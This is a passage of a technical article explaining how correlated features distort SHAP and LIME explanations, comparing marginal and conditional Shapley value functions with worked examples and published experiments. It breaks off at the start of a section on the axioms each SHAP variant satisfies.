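# How correlated features affect SHAP and LIME explanations

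## How SHAP and LIME query a model, and why correlation produces unrealistic inputs

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model takes a list of features, such as a loan applicant's age, income and occupation, and returns a number, such as the probability of default. An attribution method takes one data point, called the instance, and gives each feature a number, called its attribution, as that feature's share of the prediction. For a linear model, the shares can be read from the coefficients. A neural network or an ensemble of a thousand decision trees is much harder to interpret, so many methods treat the model as a black box. They change some of the inputs, record how the output changes, and infer the shares from the results.

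SHAP and LIME are two of the most widely used methods of this kind. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) was introduced a year earlier. More than 21,000 papers had cited the original LIME paper by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the method and its variants.

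Features in real data are often correlated. Taller people tend to weigh more, for example, and people with doctorates are rarely teenagers. Changing one feature while holding a correlated one fixed can therefore produce an input that never occurs in reality. The model still returns an output for that input, and the explanation uses it.

### Shapley values and coalitions

SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is the average increase in profit when that person joins a group of other employees, taken over all the possible groups. In SHAP, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff.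 A coalition is the set of features that the method treats as known, and the remaining features are treated as absent.

For a model with $M$ features, the attribution of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,M\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The value function $v$ gives the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. The difference in the brackets is the change in output when feature $j$ joins coalition $S$. The fraction weights this change by the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$ in a random ordering. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when $S$ is empty or contains both other features, and 1/6 for each $S$ that contains only one of them.

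Shapley values have four attractive properties, and no other attribution rule has all four. Together with $v(\varnothing)$, they add up to the prediction. Two features that contribute equally to every coalition get equal values, and a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero. The values for a sum of two games are the sums of the values for each game.

The uniqueness result takes $v$ as given, but a trained model does not come with one. The model needs a value for every feature, so it has no output for "age known, income unknown". The analyst has to choose how to represent the unknown features. Two analysts who choose differently can apply Shapley's formula correctly to the same model and instance and still report different attributions.

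### The marginal and the conditional value function

The two common approaches both fill the absent features with random values and average the model's outputs, but they draw those values from different distributions. Here $x^*$ is the instance, $x_S^*$ is its known part and $x_{\bar S}$ are the absent features.

| | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | $v(S)=E[f(x_S^*,x_{\bar S})]$ with $x_{\bar S}\sim p(x_{\bar S})$ | $v(S)=E[f(x)\mid x_S=x_S^*]$, so $x_{\bar S}\sim p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S^*)$ |
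| Absent features depend on the known ones | No | Yes |
| Other names | Interventional, off-manifold | Observational, on-manifold, conditional expectation |

The names "interventional" and "marginal" are both ambiguous. "Interventional" refers to setting the model's input values, not to changing the person or object they describe. Chen and colleagues prefer "marginal" to avoid this ambiguity, but that word also has a second meaning. Game theorists call the bracketed difference in Shapley's formula a marginal contribution, and both marginal and conditional SHAP average marginal contributions.

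For example, suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. The model is $f(x)=3x_1+x_2$, and the instance to explain is (2, 2). The model predicts 8 for this instance and 0 on average.

Under the marginal value function, knowing only $x_1$ gives 3 × 2 plus the overall mean of $x_2$, which is 0, so $v(\{1\})=6$. Likewise $v(\{2\})=2$. The attributions come out at 6 and 2, which is each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Under the conditional value function, knowing that $x_1$ is 2 raises the expected value of $x_2$ to 1.8, so $v(\{1\})=7.8$. Knowing only $x_2$ raises the expected value of $x_1$ in the same way, and $v(\{2\})=7.4$. Shapley's formula then gives

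$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(7.8-0)+\tfrac12(8-7.4)=4.2,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(7.4-0)+\tfrac12(8-7.8)=3.8$$

Both pairs sum to 8. With a correlation of zero the two methods would agree.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation. They then simplified it in two optional steps:

$$E[f(x)\mid x_S]\;\approx\;E_{x_{\bar S}}[f(x_S,x_{\bar S})]\;\approx\;f(x_S,E[x_{\bar S}])$$

The first step assumes that the features are independent, and the second that the model is linear. SHAP thus adopted the marginal value function as an approximation to the conditional one, because the conditional distribution is seldom known and hard to estimate. Much of the confusion in later papers arises because SHAP values were originally defined with the conditional value function, but the best-known algorithm for computing them uses the marginal one.

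### KernelSHAP

The KernelSHAP algorithm works with any model. *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) describes it in more detail than the original paper did. KernelSHAP has to handle the large number of coalitions and fill in values for the features missing from each one.

1. KernelSHAP chooses coalitions. With $M$ features there are $2^M$ of them, so it uses all of them only when $M$ is small and otherwise draws a sample.
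2. For each coalition $S$ it takes $K$ rows from the background data, a sample of real rows that usually comes from the training set. In each row it overwrites the known features with the instance's values, runs the model on the result, and averages the $K$ outputs: $v(S)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K f(x_S^*,x_{\bar S}^k)$.
3. It fits the attributions by weighted least squares. That is, it finds the $\phi$ values that minimise

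$$\sum_S\Bigl(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Bigr)^2 k(M,S),\qquad k(M,S)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

With these weights, and with every coalition included, the regression returns exactly the Shapley values. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces $\phi_0$ to equal the average prediction and the whole sum to equal the instance's prediction. With ten features, a coalition of one feature has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five, so a sample that favours very small and very large coalitions works well. For 20 features there are about a million coalitions, and the SHAP software library re-evaluates the model 2,088 times by default.

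The inputs in step 2 are hybrid inputs, which combine values from the instance with values from a background row. All the absent values in a hybrid come from the same row, so they fit together. If height and weight are both absent, the method fills in the height and weight of one real person. Any mismatch is between the known features and the absent ones. Chen and colleagues point out that this is a milder assumption than full independence, which would draw each absent feature separately.

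This milder disruption still breaks many pairs of features. A coalition of $s$ out of $M$ features separates $s(M-s)$ pairs, so with ten features it separates 9 of the 45 pairs when one feature is known and 25 when five are. Averaging over coalitions does not remove the problem for any particular pair. Each term in the attribution of $x_1$ compares an output with $x_1$ known to an output with $x_1$ absent, while $x_2$ is either known in both or absent in both. Every term therefore includes an output in which only one of the two features is known.

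The choice of background data can also produce unrealistic inputs. The SHAP library's documentation suggests using the whole training set for small problems and, for larger ones, a single reference value or a summary by clustering. A row of averages may be unrealistic even before it is combined with the row being explained. For example, the mean of a gender column coded 0 and 1 is a value that no row contains.

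### TreeSHAP and its two routes

A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests, such as whether $x_1$ exceeds 0, until it reaches a leaf that holds a number. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, used this structure to compute attributions without listing the coalitions, so the running time grows with the square of the trees' depth instead of with $2^M$. They reported explaining a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

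Their algorithm, now called path-dependent, needs no background data. To find $v(S)$, it starts at the top of the tree. When a split uses a known feature, it follows the instance's branch. When the feature is absent, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went down it. The result captures only part of the correlation, although the 2018 paper presents it as an estimate of the conditional expectation. Row counts below a split include only the rows that went down that branch, so they reflect some of the correlation with the split's feature, while the counts above it reflect none. Aas and colleagues describe the method as accounting for some of the dependence but not all, and *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) attributes this to an implicit assumption that the features a tree splits on are independent of the rest.

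In the two-feature example, suppose a tree returns 1 if both features exceed 0 and 0 otherwise, and splits on $x_1$ first. With correlation 0.9, $x_2$ exceeds 0 in 86% of the rows where $x_1$ does, and both exceed 0 in 43% of all rows. Consider an instance where both features exceed 0. When only $x_1$ is known, the algorithm follows the instance through the first split, weights the branches of the second by their share of rows, and returns 0.86. When only $x_2$ is known, the algorithm gives each branch of the first split half the weight and returns 0.50, as though the two features were unrelated. The attributions are 0.46 for $x_1$ and 0.11 for $x_2$.

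Yet the function, the data and the instance are all symmetric in the two features, and marginal SHAP and conditional SHAP both give 0.29 to each. If the tree split on $x_2$ first, it would compute the same function, but the path-dependent attributions would swap. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) constructs pairs of trees that compute the same function but whose path-dependent attributions rank the features differently. Marginal and conditional attributions depend on the function, not on how the tree is structured. In the GitHub discussion *TreeSHAP is not exact*, a user reported the same asymmetry in a one-tree model he had trained on symmetric data.

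The second route, interventional TreeSHAP, uses background data to compute the marginal value function. It gives the same average that KernelSHAP would get from hybrid inputs if it evaluated every coalition, so it breaks the same correlations. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) describes it as perturbing features without regard to their joint distribution. The running time grows in proportion to the number of background rows, and the SHAP documentation recommends using 100 to 1,000 rows.

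Since version 0.47, which SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date to March 2025, TreeSHAP's default setting has been "auto", which computes interventional values if the user passes background data and path-dependent values if not. The notes for the September 2026 pre-release list no change to this. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, writes that recent releases default to the marginal value function, but this is true only when the user supplies background data. If a paper reports only "TreeSHAP values", readers cannot tell which kind they are.

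### LIME

LIME approximates the complex model near the instance with a simple, usually linear, model called a local surrogate. It chooses the surrogate $g$ that minimises $L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$. The first term is the weighted squared gap between $f$ and $g$ over a set of perturbed inputs, where the weights $\pi_x$ are larger for inputs closer to the instance. The second term penalises complexity. The coefficients of $g$ serve as the attributions. In tabular data, each perturbed input keeps some of the instance's features and replaces the others, and LIME samples each replacement independently. This breaks even the correlations among the replaced features, which KernelSHAP preserves by using whole rows. The weights do not correct for this, because in the standard form that Knab and colleagues give, closeness depends only on how many features have changed. In the example, the inputs (2, 1.8)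 and (2, −1) therefore count equally, though the first is ordinary and the second practically never occurs.

### How unrealistic the hybrid inputs are

The data manifold is the region of feature space where real data lie, and inputs outside it are off-manifold. For the two-feature example, we can calculate how often marginal sampling produces off-manifold inputs.

Among real data points with $x_1 = 2$, $x_2$ has mean 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and standard deviation $\sqrt{1-0.9^2}$, or 0.44, so the central 95% of its values lie between 0.95 and 2.65. Marginal sampling ignores $x_1$ and draws $x_2$ from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Only 17% of those draws fall within the realistic range, and nearly all the rest fall below it. A typical hybrid, (2, 0), has an $x_2$ more than four standard deviations below the mean of 1.8, and the data are about 4,500 times less dense there than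 at the instance.

The share rises quickly with the correlation:

| Correlation | Realistic range of $x_2$ when $x_1=2$ | Marginal draws outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.96 to 1.96 | 5% |
| 0.5 | −0.70 to 2.70 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 0.00 to 2.80 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 to 2.65 | 83% |
| 0.99 | 1.70 to 2.26 | 97% |

The figure also depends on the instance. It is 39% when the correlation is 0.9 and $x_1$ is at its mean of 0. It is worse for unusual instances, which are often the ones people want explained.

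The 95% line is a convention, since a normal distribution has no edge and realism in this example is a matter of degree. Census data have clearer limits on what is realistic. *Getting explainability right part 2*, a blog post by the technology company Faculty, considers a model that predicts income from the 1994 US census and gives the example of a 17-year-old "married single person" with a doctorate. Suppose the instance is a married 45-year-old with a doctorate and the background row is an unmarried 17-year-old pupil. If the coalition contains education and marital status but not age or relationship status, KernelSHAP combines the doctorate and the marriage with the pupil's age and single relationship status. The model's income prediction for this hybrid then enters the average with the same weight as its prediction for any hybrid that could exist.

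## The case for explaining a model only on realistic inputs

Training does not correct a model's bad outputs for inputs unlike any row in the training data, so those outputs depend on how the learning algorithm extrapolates. Marginal SHAP averages them into its attributions, which is one reason critics object to it. A separate reason is that it samples the absent features without using the information that the known features give about them.

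### What the known features reveal about the absent ones

Aas and colleagues treat the value function as an estimate of the model's prediction for an instance when only some of its features are known. Under squared error, the best estimate is the conditional expectation. Marginal SHAP gives a worse estimate because it ignores the dependence between the known and unknown features.

In the model $f(x)=3x_1+x_2$, with a correlation of 0.9 between the features, the marginal value for real rows with $x_1=2$ is 6 and the conditional value is 7.8. As estimates of the model's output on those rows, they have mean squared errors of 3.43 and 0.19, respectively. For this reason, Aas and colleagues warn that ignoring dependence can produce very wrong explanations even when the model is linear.

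This objection applies even when the model behaves as expected, as it does at the hybrid input (2, 0), where it returns the 6 its formula implies. But the objection holds only if the reader accepts the conditional expectation as the goal. An analyst who wants to know how the formula combines its inputs can reject that goal and call the marginal attributions, 6 and 2, correct. The argument from extrapolation is harder to reject on these grounds, because it concerns outputs that reveal little about the relationship the model learned.

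### What models do where they have no data

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, studied permutation importance, an older method that scores a feature for the model as a whole. It shuffles the feature's column and measures how much the model's error grows. Each shuffled row keeps its other values but takes this feature's value from another row, so the method breaks correlations just as marginal SHAP does when one feature is absent.

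In their simplest experiment, the outcome is $x_1$ plus a little noise. A second feature, $x_2$, has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$ but no influence on the outcome. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 200 points and repeated this 100 times. The forest's output depended on $x_1$ alone near the data, but on both features in the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low.

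This happens because a tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows in the leaf that an input reaches. No training rows lie in the corner where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, so the leaf that covers this corner must extend to an area that has some. In some trees the leaf includes rows where both features are high, and in others rows where both are low. The forest averages these very different predictions. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many rows into the empty corners and changes their predictions, so $x_2$ appears to matter.

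Hooker and colleagues trained 100 small neural networks on the same kind of data and found that their outputs diverged as inputs moved away from that data. Networks that perform equally well on real data can therefore get different importance scores.

A larger simulation, with ten features and 2,000 rows, measured the effect on rankings. Five of the features had the same coefficient, 1. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for every type of model. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, permutation importance ranked that pair above the other three for both forests and neural networks, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The ranking stayed correct for linear models, because a linear model fitted to linear data extrapolates well. Hooker and colleagues conclude that large bias requires both correlated features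 and a flexible model, a combination they call very common in practice.

More data only partly solves the problem. In a version where the correlated pair had a coefficient of 0.8, larger samples removed the bias when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong, and some bias remained at 5,000 rows. An analyst who repeatedly drops the lowest-ranked feature could therefore keep both features in a correlated pair and discard others that predict better.

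Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, measured the extrapolation itself. They shuffled a feature, found the leaf each shuffled row reached, and calculated the row's average distance from the training rows in that leaf. For comparison, they did the same with a column of random numbers added before training. In simulated data with 500 rows, shuffling features with a correlation of 0.75 moved rows significantly farther from their leaf's training rows than shuffling the random column did. A correlation of 0.25 made little difference. The effect also appeared for the sine and cosine of the same angle, which were uncorrelated but still depended on each other.

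In one of these simulations, permutation importance ranked the two independent features last among the real features, while a conditional version of the method ranked them first. Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional version as the truth, so part of the difference comes from their choice of target. The distances do not depend on this choice, so they are better evidence that extrapolation occurs.

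These results apply to SHAP only to the extent that it evaluates the model in the same empty regions. Hooker and colleagues are inconsistent on whether it does. They write that some implementations of Shapley values share the structure they criticise, but they also list SHAP and LIME among methods that evaluate the model close to the instance and so should avoid extrapolation. The first statement is the accurate one for KernelSHAP, which evaluates the model at hybrids such as (2, 0) when the instance is (2, 2).

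*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels "dog". If an explanation method blacks out many pixels at once to treat them as absent, its explanation for a real picture of a dog may depend heavily on this quirk.

*Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) reports evidence of a similar problem in a network that recognised handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. Under marginal sampling, the attributions came mainly from very large coalitions, in which only a few pixels had been replaced. When more pixels were replaced, the network's output carried little information about the digit. Under conditional sampling, the output was informative with far fewer known pixels.

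### Three models that agree on every real point

An extreme case shows how much freedom the data can leave. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ still have mean 0 and variance 1, but are now equal in every row. Consider three models:

- $f_A(x)=x_1$
- $f_B(x)=x_2$
- $f_C(x)=x_1+2x_1(x_1-x_2)$

The last term of $f_C$ is zero whenever the features are equal, so all three models give the same output for every real row. They have the same accuracy on any test set, and at the instance (2, 2) they all predict 2.

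Marginal SHAP needs four coalition values to explain $f_C$:

- **No features known.** Both values come from the same background row, so they are equal and the last term vanishes. The average output is the mean of $x_1$, and $v(\varnothing)=0$.
- **Only $x_1$ known.** The output is $2+4(2-x_2)$. Since $x_2$ averages 0, $v(\{1\})=10$.
- **Only $x_2$ known.** The output is $x_1+2x_1^2-4x_1$. Since $x_1$ averages 0 and $x_1^2$ averages 1, $v(\{2\})=2$.
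- **Both known.** The output is the prediction itself, so $v(\{1,2\})=2$.

Shapley's formula then gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(10-0)+\tfrac12(2-2)=5,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(2-0)+\tfrac12(2-10)=-3$$

The conditional SHAP calculation is the same for all three models. Knowing either feature reveals the other, so $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ are both 2, and each feature gets an attribution of 1.

| Model | Marginal $v(\{1\})$ | Marginal $v(\{2\})$ | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
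|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_A$ | 2 | 0 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| $f_B$ | 0 | 2 | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| $f_C$ | 10 | 2 | (5, −3) | (1, 1) |

A user who reads the last marginal result would conclude that $x_2$ pulled the prediction down by 3. The attribution is negative because the value falls from 10 to 2 when $x_2$ is added to $x_1$, but the 10 is an average over inputs such as (2, 0) that never occur. Replacing the 2 in front of the last term with any number $c$ leaves the model's predictions on real rows unchanged, but the marginal attributions become $2+1.5c$ and $-1.5c$, which can be any pair of values that sums to 2.

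Frye and colleagues generalize this argument. When a few hidden variables determine many features with little noise, the features satisfy constraints, such as $x_1-x_2=0$ in this example. Adding a multiple of a constraint to any of the model's inputs changes its formula but not its outputs on real data, so every model belongs to a large family of models that no amount of real data can distinguish. Conditional SHAP explains every model in the family the same way, while marginal SHAP can explain each one differently.

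Real features are seldom exactly equal, and any difference between them helps distinguish the models. With a correlation of 0.99, the outputs of $f_A$ and $f_B$ typically differ by 0.14 on real rows. A large, clean dataset would show which model fits better, but a small or noisy one might not. In practice, the data usually constrain the model weakly in these regions, so the arbitrariness is a matter of degree. Conditional SHAP's consistency also has a drawback, because it gives $x_2$ half the credit in $f_A$, which never uses $x_2$.

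### An experiment with a known cause

Explanations are hard to grade because the right answer is usually unknown. Frye and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew why each outlier was unusual. It had 10,000 rows and 20 features. Each row had a hidden value of 0 or 1, and in 99% of rows all 20 features were noisy readings of this value. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. These rows are outliers because their first five features disagree with the other fifteen.

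Frye and colleagues made eight versions of the dataset, with noise standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.15. They trained an isolation forest on each version. An isolation forest is a detector that splits the data at random and flags rows it can separate in few splits. Every forest identified the outliers with 100% accuracy. The researchers knew the data's distribution, so they could sample from it directly for both kinds of SHAP, with no error from estimating it. They counted an explanation as correct only if the first five features received the five largest attributions.

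About a quarter of marginal SHAP's explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level, and two-thirds were wrong at a noise level of 0.15. Conditional SHAP had a far lower error rate at every noise level. In one example with noise of 0.05, marginal SHAP gave feature 7, which was normal, a larger attribution than three of the five features that made the row an outlier.

Feature 7 gets this credit because of the hybrids. Suppose the outlier's first five features are near 0 and the rest are near 1, and only feature 7 is known. Half of the background rows have a hidden value of 0. Combining one of these rows with the known feature produces nineteen values near 0 and one near 1, which the forest is likely to flag. Learning feature 7 therefore seems to make the row more suspicious. Conditional sampling would nearly always fill the other nineteen features with values near 1, so the row would look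 normal.

The recorded outputs support this account. When the coalition included none of the first five features, the forest's outputs under conditional sampling matched its outputs on real rows. Under marginal sampling, the outputs followed a very different distribution, and many hybrids counted as outliers. Frye and colleagues attribute the errors to uncontrolled model behaviour off the data manifold. But the forest may have handled the hybrids sensibly, because a row with nineteen zeros and a single one is an anomaly that a good detector should flag. The explanation still failed because the method had introduced anomalies that the original row did not contain.

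The experiment is therefore strong evidence that hybrids can ruin an explanation even when the model is accurate, and weaker evidence that the model's outputs for hybrids are arbitrary. Strict scoring also raises the error rate, because an explanation that gets four of the five features right counts as wrong. The task raises it further, because the model has to detect broken correlations, which puts an explanation method that breaks them itself at a particular disadvantage. Explanations of a model that predicts income or house prices may not have the same error rates.

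### Checks on real data

Frye and colleagues also compared the two methods on measurements of abalone, a type of shellfish. They trained a neural network to classify each animal as younger or older than the median age, and it was right 78% of the time. Seven of the eight features were weights and lengths, which rise together as the animal grows.

This comparison used global Shapley values, which average each feature's contribution to the predicted probability of the correct class over all rows. Each value should therefore represent the feature's share of the model's accuracy. The two methods gave very different results. Marginal SHAP gave one feature a large negative value, which would mean that the feature made the model less accurate, whereas the conditional values remained positive.

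A small synthetic example suggests how this can happen. Its two features can be read as disease severity and treatment intensity, and its outcome as death. Patients with severe disease get more treatment and die more often, but at any given severity, more treatment slightly lowers the risk. Marginal sampling gives too much weight to rare combinations, such as a mild case with intensive treatment that ends in death. The treatment's global value becomes negative even though treatment helps predict the outcome. The abalone results show that the choice of method matters a great deal and that marginal values can lose their intended meaning, but they do not show that each conditional value is right, because the correct values for those data are unknown.

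Frye and colleagues used data on drug use for an independent check. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had ever taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features, including use of mushrooms and ecstasy. The forest was right 82.2% of the time. Because the features had so few possible combinations, the researchers could compute conditional values directly by drawing real people who matched on the known features.

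They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and used each forest's accuracy as the value of its coalition. This calculation uses no hybrid inputs, because each forest receives only the features it was trained on. The resulting attributions agreed with the original forest's conditional values but not with its marginal ones.

Theory predicts this agreement. If a model's probabilities match the true ones, its conditional value for a coalition is the true probability of the outcome given those features. A good model trained on those features alone would learn the same probability. Likewise, in the linear example, if $3x_1+x_2$ is the true relationship, a linear model refitted on $x_1$ alone has a coefficient of 3.9 and predicts 7.8 when $x_1$ is 2, which equals the conditional $v(\{1\})$. The check therefore confirms that conditional SHAP measures how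 well each feature predicts the outcome, but it does not show whether the original forest relied on the features to the same degree.

On the same data, values from path-dependent TreeSHAP, the version meant to estimate the conditional expectation, roughly followed the marginal ones. They were larger than the marginal values for the most predictive feature and somewhat smaller for the others, because trees tend to split on predictive features first and the algorithm gives early splits more weight.

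Hooker and colleagues ran a comparable check on hourly bicycle rentals. They ranked 14 features by ordinary permutation importance, then shuffled each feature again and retrained the forest before measuring the loss of accuracy. Many ranks were similar, but temperature appeared important under the first method and quite unimportant under the second. Extrapolation may explain only part of this gap, because the dataset also records a "feels-like" temperature that a retrained forest can use instead.

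### Whether behaviour off the data is worth knowing

Defenders of marginal SHAP can reply that strange outputs on unrealistic inputs are still facts about the model. A deployed model may receive a mistyped value, or data from a population in which the old correlations don't hold. If $f_C$ returns 10 for the input (2, 0), its owner would want to know. On this view, conditional SHAP hides a defect by giving $f_C$ the same explanation as $f_A$.

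Hooker and colleagues accept part of this reply. They distinguish estimating the true relationship behind the data from auditing a fixed model, where the analyst only wants to summarise what the model does. Their claim of bias concerns the first task, and they write that the right measure for the second depends on the application.

But marginal SHAP is a poor instrument for finding such defects. Consider a fourth model, $f_D(x)=x_1+100(x_1-x_2)^2$, which also agrees with the others on every real row. For the input (2, 0) it returns 402. At the instance (2, 2), the extra term adds 500 to both $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$, which become 502 and 500. These additions cancel:

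$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(502-0)+\tfrac12(2-500)=2,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(500-0)+\tfrac12(2-502)=0$$

Marginal SHAP gives $f_D$ the same attributions as the harmless $f_A$, even though $f_D$ behaves far more strangely off the data than $f_C$ does. When strange outputs do affect the attributions, as with $f_C$, the user cannot tell their effect from ordinary influence. Running the model on (2, 0) reveals both defects. The reply is therefore a good reason to test a model on unusual inputs and report those tests separately, but a weak reason to average the results into the explanation of an ordinary prediction.

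More seriously, an auditor who relies on marginal attributions alone may miss a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. Frye and colleagues show that explanations built on unrealistic inputs can hide this dependence.

Conditional SHAP reduces the dependence on poorly constrained outputs but does not remove it. Yeh and colleagues point out that conditional values are also sensitive to changes in the model where data are sparse, because a conditional distribution adds up to 1 however rare the value it is conditioned on. With a correlation of 0.9 and an instance at (4, 4), conditional sampling draws values of $x_2$ around 3.6. These inputs are realistic given that $x_1$ is 4, but only about 3 rows in 100,000 have an $x_1$ that high, so the model may have had almost no training data there.

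## The case for breaking correlations on purpose

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that marginal SHAP should break correlations, which the objections so far treat as a flaw. They argue that SHAP should use the marginal expectation, which Lundberg and Lee offered as an approximation, instead of the conditional expectation. If they are right, estimating the conditional expectation more closely, as Aas and colleagues do, makes SHAP worse.

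### Observing a value and setting it

The argument rests on the distinction in causal inference between observing a value and intervening on it. Suppose a bank's application form has fields for age and income, and older applicants tend to earn more. A clerk who observes a high income on a form can infer that the applicant is probably older than average. If the clerk intervenes by typing in a high income, the clerk learns nothing about the applicant's age, and the age field doesn't change.

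The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation $do(X_1=x_1)$ for an intervention. Suppose an outcome $Y$ depends on three variables that are correlated because they share a common cause. The expected outcome after observing $x_1$ and after setting it are

$$E[Y\mid X_1=x_1]=\int E[Y\mid x_1,x_2,x_3]\,p(x_2,x_3\mid x_1)\,dx_2\,dx_3$$

$$E[Y\mid do(X_1=x_1)]=\int E[Y\mid x_1,x_2,x_3]\,p(x_2,x_3)\,dx_2\,dx_3$$

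The two formulas differ only in how they weight $x_2$ and $x_3$. A high observed $x_1$ comes with unusual values of $x_2$ and $x_3$, so the first formula mixes their influence with that of $x_1$. The second formula isolates the influence of $x_1$.

### From interventions to marginal SHAP

Janzing and colleagues apply this distinction to a trained model:

1. They separate the real features, such as an applicant's actual income, from the model's inputs, which are numbers in a computer. The two normally match, but anyone with access to the model can change an input without changing the applicant.
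2. They draw the causal structure. The real features may influence one another in any way. Each real feature determines its own input, and the inputs together determine the output. No input influences another.
3. They treat "only the features in $S$ are known" as an intervention that sets those inputs to the instance's values. This cuts the link between those inputs and the real features behind them. The other inputs still copy their real features, so they keep their usual joint distribution.
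4. They average the output over that distribution:

$$E[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S^*)]=\int f(x_S^*,x_{\bar S})\,p(x_{\bar S})\,dx_{\bar S}=E[f(x_S^*,x_{\bar S})]$$

The result is the marginal value function. The intervention leaves the correlations among the absent features intact, which also justifies KernelSHAP's use of whole background rows. The analyst doesn't need to know whether age affects income or the reverse, only that the model's inputs cause its output.

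The first step, separating real features from the model's inputs, is easier to dispute. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) does not make this separation, because marginal attributions then capture only direct effects. For example, if age raises income and the model uses only income, age gets an attribution of zero.

### Credit for a feature the model never reads

Janzing and colleagues object to conditional SHAP mainly because it can credit a feature the model ignores. Take the two features with correlation 0.9 and the instance (2, 2), but let the model be $f(x)=x_1$. The prediction is 2 and the average prediction is 0.

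Under the marginal value function, $v(\{1\})=2$. Knowing only $x_2$ leaves $x_1$ at its overall mean, so $v(\{2\})=0$. The attributions are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(2-0)+\tfrac12(2-0)=2,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(2-2)=0$$

Under the conditional value function, $v(\{1\})$ is still 2, but an $x_2$ of 2 raises the expected value of $x_1$ to 1.8, so $v(\{2\})=1.8$. The attributions become

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(2-0)+\tfrac12(2-1.8)=1.1,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1.8-0)+\tfrac12(2-2)=0.9$$

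Conditional SHAP gives 45% of the prediction to an input that someone could delete from the program without changing any output.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a general formula for a linear model $\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$ whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$:

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2),\qquad \phi_2=\beta_2x_2+\tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_1x_2-\beta_2x_1)$$

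The first term in each is the marginal attribution, and the second is the credit shifted between the features by their correlation. When $\beta_2=0$, $x_2$ still gets $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\beta_1x_2$ even though the model doesn't use it. This can produce odd explanations at ordinary points. At (0, 0.8), the model $f(x)=x_1$ predicts 0, exactly its average, and marginal SHAP gives both features zero. Conditional SHAP gives $x_1$ an attribution of −0.36 and $x_2$ one of 0.36, because the average prediction for points with $x_2=0.8$ is higher than the model's prediction at this point.

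The credit also depends on which unused features the analyst includes. If a dataset held nine exact copies of $x_1$ and the model used only the original, conditional SHAP would split the credit equally among all ten. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found a milder version of this in US health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, then explained it using conditional SHAP with and without body mass index (BMI) as an extra feature. When BMI was included, it received credit although the model did not use it, and the other features became relatively less important. Marginal SHAP gave BMI no credit.

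Janzing and colleagues also tested both methods on linear models, taking each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean as the correct attribution. They used simulated normal data with three and ten features, and sensor readings from smartphones. For the smartphone data, they repeatedly picked four of the 561 features at random and fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three. Marginal SHAP came closer to the assumed answer each time. But for a linear model, marginal SHAP equals that answer by definition, so its errors come only from imprecise computation, while the errors of conditional SHAP also include the difference between the two definitions. The experiments show how large that difference can be, but they give no independent reason to prefer either definition.

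### The axioms each variant breaks

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) raised the problem of unused features shortly before Janzing and colleagues did, but without the causal argument. They noted that researchers justify SHAP by citing Shapley's uniqueness theorem, yet use several versions of SHAP that give different attributions. So they restated the axioms as properties of the model and checked each version against them.

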